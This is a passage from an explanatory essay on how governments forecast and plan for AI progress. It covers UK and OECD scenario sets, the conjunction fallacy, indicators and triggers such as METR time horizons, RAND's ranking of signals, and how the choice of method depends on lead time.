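*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the UK's Government Office for Science built its scenarios. In 2023 the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain, such as capability and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each.

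The 2026 edition rates six factors from 1 to 5, and the office describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations. In one of these, Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict causes a hardware shock by disrupting supply chains. Compute becomes scarce, and AI progress slows after 2028. Businesses turn to cheaper models with downloadable weights, and China becomes the main AI supplier outside the United States and Europe. The office gives no likelihood for this scenario, but a government department can still use it to check whether its plans depend on access to the best American models.

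In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The experts they interviewed mostly expected one of the two middle scenarios but had little confidence in their predictions. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four.

In the OECD's lowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025, whereas in the British set even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026. Neither set gives probabilities, but deciding which futures are plausible enough to include requires a judgment about likelihood.

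In software, AI has already passed the OECD's lowest scenario. That scenario draws on evidence up to October 2025 and has AI handling tasks that take people hours. About a year after that cutoff, leading models could complete some software tasks that take people a work week. The scenario also covers other abilities, including social interaction and robotics, and progress in software doesn't settle whether those will stall at their 2025 level.

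### How scenarios mislead

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

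The two answers can't both be right, because every future with both events also includes a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause had occurred, and forget that the cause itself is uncertain. An AI scenario with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 35% chance of happening in full.

Scenarios can also make people underestimate events that have many possible causes. Five independent threats to chip supply, each with a 3% chance, together give a 14% chance that at least one occurs. A story about any one of them sounds far-fetched, so a reader may dismiss all five. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

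A set of scenarios may also omit what actually happens. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites the rise of large language models as something observers failed to foresee. It warns that scenario planning may be even worse than forecasting at this, because it may assume more about how events will unfold and offer no way to notice that every scenario is wrong. Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored against outcomes as forecasts eventually can.

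Planners can partly make up for this by revising their scenarios. By 2026 the Government Office for Science had rewritten all five of its 2023 scenarios. It replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also added a future in which AI is highly capable but has not replaced most workers.

A forecaster can add a row for "something else" to a conditional forecast to see how much an omitted condition could matter. Suppose this row gets a probability of 10% in the example and the probabilities of the other conditions shrink in proportion. If the chance of reaching the target under "something else" could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the total lies between 52% and 60%.

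### Indicators and triggers

An indicator is a quantity that planners watch because they expect it to change before, or at the start of, an event they care about. A trigger is a threshold at which they have agreed to act. Choosing the trigger in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome news. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress: AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

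The first trigger needs a more exact definition. By METR's measure, leading models succeed half the time on tasks that take about a work week, and the Government Office for Science mentions early signs that AI can do tasks lasting weeks. AI has either already met the trigger or is still well short of it, depending on the required success rate and the kind of software.

Even a good indicator can produce many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a sharp fall in chip supply has a 10% chance in any given period. An indicator gives warning before 80% of such falls, but it also goes off in 10% of the periods without one. In 1,000 periods there would be 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. An alarm would still be informative, since it would lower the forecast in the first table from 57% to about 40%. If a stricter threshold gave warning before only 50%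 of the falls but went off in just 2% of the other periods, 74% of alarms would be correct.

A trigger based on memory prices would have correctly detected the shortage in 2026, but it would have been a false warning of an imminent slowdown in AI progress, because leading models kept improving at least as fast as before.

Alarms can also come too late, since METR may not measure a model until some time after its release. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month delay means AI can already do tasks 1.8 times as long as the latest measured time horizon. Measurement error can add to the delay. In METR's January 2026 test suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals about five months of progress.

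Planners can get earlier warning from hardware indicators if they watch the first stages of production. A fall in TSMC's logic production, for example, comes almost four months before a fall in deliveries.

AI companies keep some of the most useful indicators secret. Sarma and colleagues list internal productivity figures, records of code changes and data on how research projects progress. Companies may fear that publishing these would help competitors or draw regulators' attention. The researchers propose standard formats for sharing such data securely with regulators or trusted evaluators.

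The public figures are hard to use as triggers. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads was 26% in August, about halfway to the 50% trigger. Companies have an incentive to report a high share to impress investors, or one just below 50% if they expect new rules at that level. A rising share also doesn't prove that research is getting faster, since companies may need more automation just to maintain their pace. Genewein and colleagues still consider tracking the automation of AI research a fairly modest step that could greatly improve forecasts.

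### RAND's ranking of signals

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge how soon human-level AI might arrive:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | AI needs compute, but compute alone doesn't guarantee capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can spend too much or too little |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ, and participants may be biased |
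| Scaling laws | Medium | They may fail when training methods change |
| Forecasts of specific dates | Low | They have no track record and depend heavily on assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how quickly AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The high ratings for compute and investment are reasonable on that basis, because many people can count chips and spending, and the results don't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence.

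The high rating for forecasts moving earlier seems too generous. Survey participants, traders and modelers read the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

Sarma and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but not for one that needs two years to pass a law.

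### Two objections to planning for a range

Given these ratings, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures instead of planning for only one date. They compare this to defense planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend starting with measures that help in many futures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems.

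One objection is that nobody can afford to prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present problems, and that premature rules can favor large companies over small ones. They also admit that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution.

Planners can limit what they spend on a precaution by comparing its cost with the loss they want to avoid. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on reserve computing capacity that would prevent a $30 billion loss if chip supply fell sharply. The reserve is worth buying if the probability of such a fall is above 2/30, or about 7%. The first two forecasters in the invented example put it at 10% and 30%, so both would buy the reserve, while someone who put it at 3% would not. Planners therefore need probabilities, but a rough estimate is often enough.

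This is also a reason to start from a decision and then ask for the forecast it needs. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that AI forecasting questions are rarely chosen this way. One tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, a number few people need to make a decision.

The other objection is that a trigger is useless if AI changes faster than people can respond. Suppose a government needs a year to introduce new rules and wants them in place before AI can do month-long tasks (167 hours of work). If time horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original study, they grow 3.3-fold in a year, so the government should start when they reach 51 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold, so it should start at 17 hours. If the government waited for 51 hours and growth followed the faster rate, AI could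 already do tasks of about three months by the time the rules were ready.

Leading models passed 17 hours during 2026, so in this example the time to start is already in the past. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines most of the preparations they recommend would come too late. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and that yearly assessments would be too slow. They want analysts to combine many indicators and update them constantly, as financial firms do with market data.

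The objection is strong against waiting for a trigger before starting slow work, such as writing laws or training inspectors, but much weaker for actions that take days or weeks, such as revising a forecast or postponing a purchase. Sarma and colleagues also advise against triggers that set off a response automatically, because people disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives. AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger that only requires a review within a month avoids some of this difficulty, though officials can still hold the review and do nothing.

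### Matching the method to the lead time

Two simple calculations show why a method that works for next year may not work for the next decade. One assumes a 3% annual chance of a sharp fall in chip supply. The other assumes effective compute grows between fivefold and twentyfold a year, a range around the tenfold rate that Genewein and colleagues use.

| Lead time | Chance of at least one sharp fall in supply | Gap between the slow and fast growth paths | Main method |
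|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 4-fold | Extending a recent trend |
| 3 years | 9% | 64-fold | Conditional forecasts |
| 10 years | 26% | About a million-fold | Scenarios with indicators |

Developers have already ordered many of the chips they will use over the next year, and some of the next models are in training. A recent trend is a good starting point for a one-year forecast because its errors are smallest at short lead times. The forecaster should adjust the trend for known changes, such as a new export rule. Combining several people's judgments helps most with events that have no trend. Forecasters can use indicators to check early in the year whether the forecast is going wrong.

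Three years is long enough for supply to change direction, since a new memory factory takes at least two years to build and equip. But the main possibilities are still few enough to list, and a conditional forecast can use what planners know about many of the factories and power plants that could be running by then. The forecaster should publish the whole table so that readers can change the weights when supply changes.

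Over ten years, the range of outcomes is so wide that, as Genewein and colleagues warn, an average or median may tell decision-makers little. Someone choosing where to build a power plant or what to teach future programmers learns more by testing the plan against several scenarios. Forecasts with specific dates can still help set the limits of those scenarios, especially for slow-moving quantities such as electricity supply. The indicators should show which scenario events are approaching and when events no longer fit any of them. The British office rewrote its scenarios after three years, but the OECD's lowest scenario was out of date for software after about a year.
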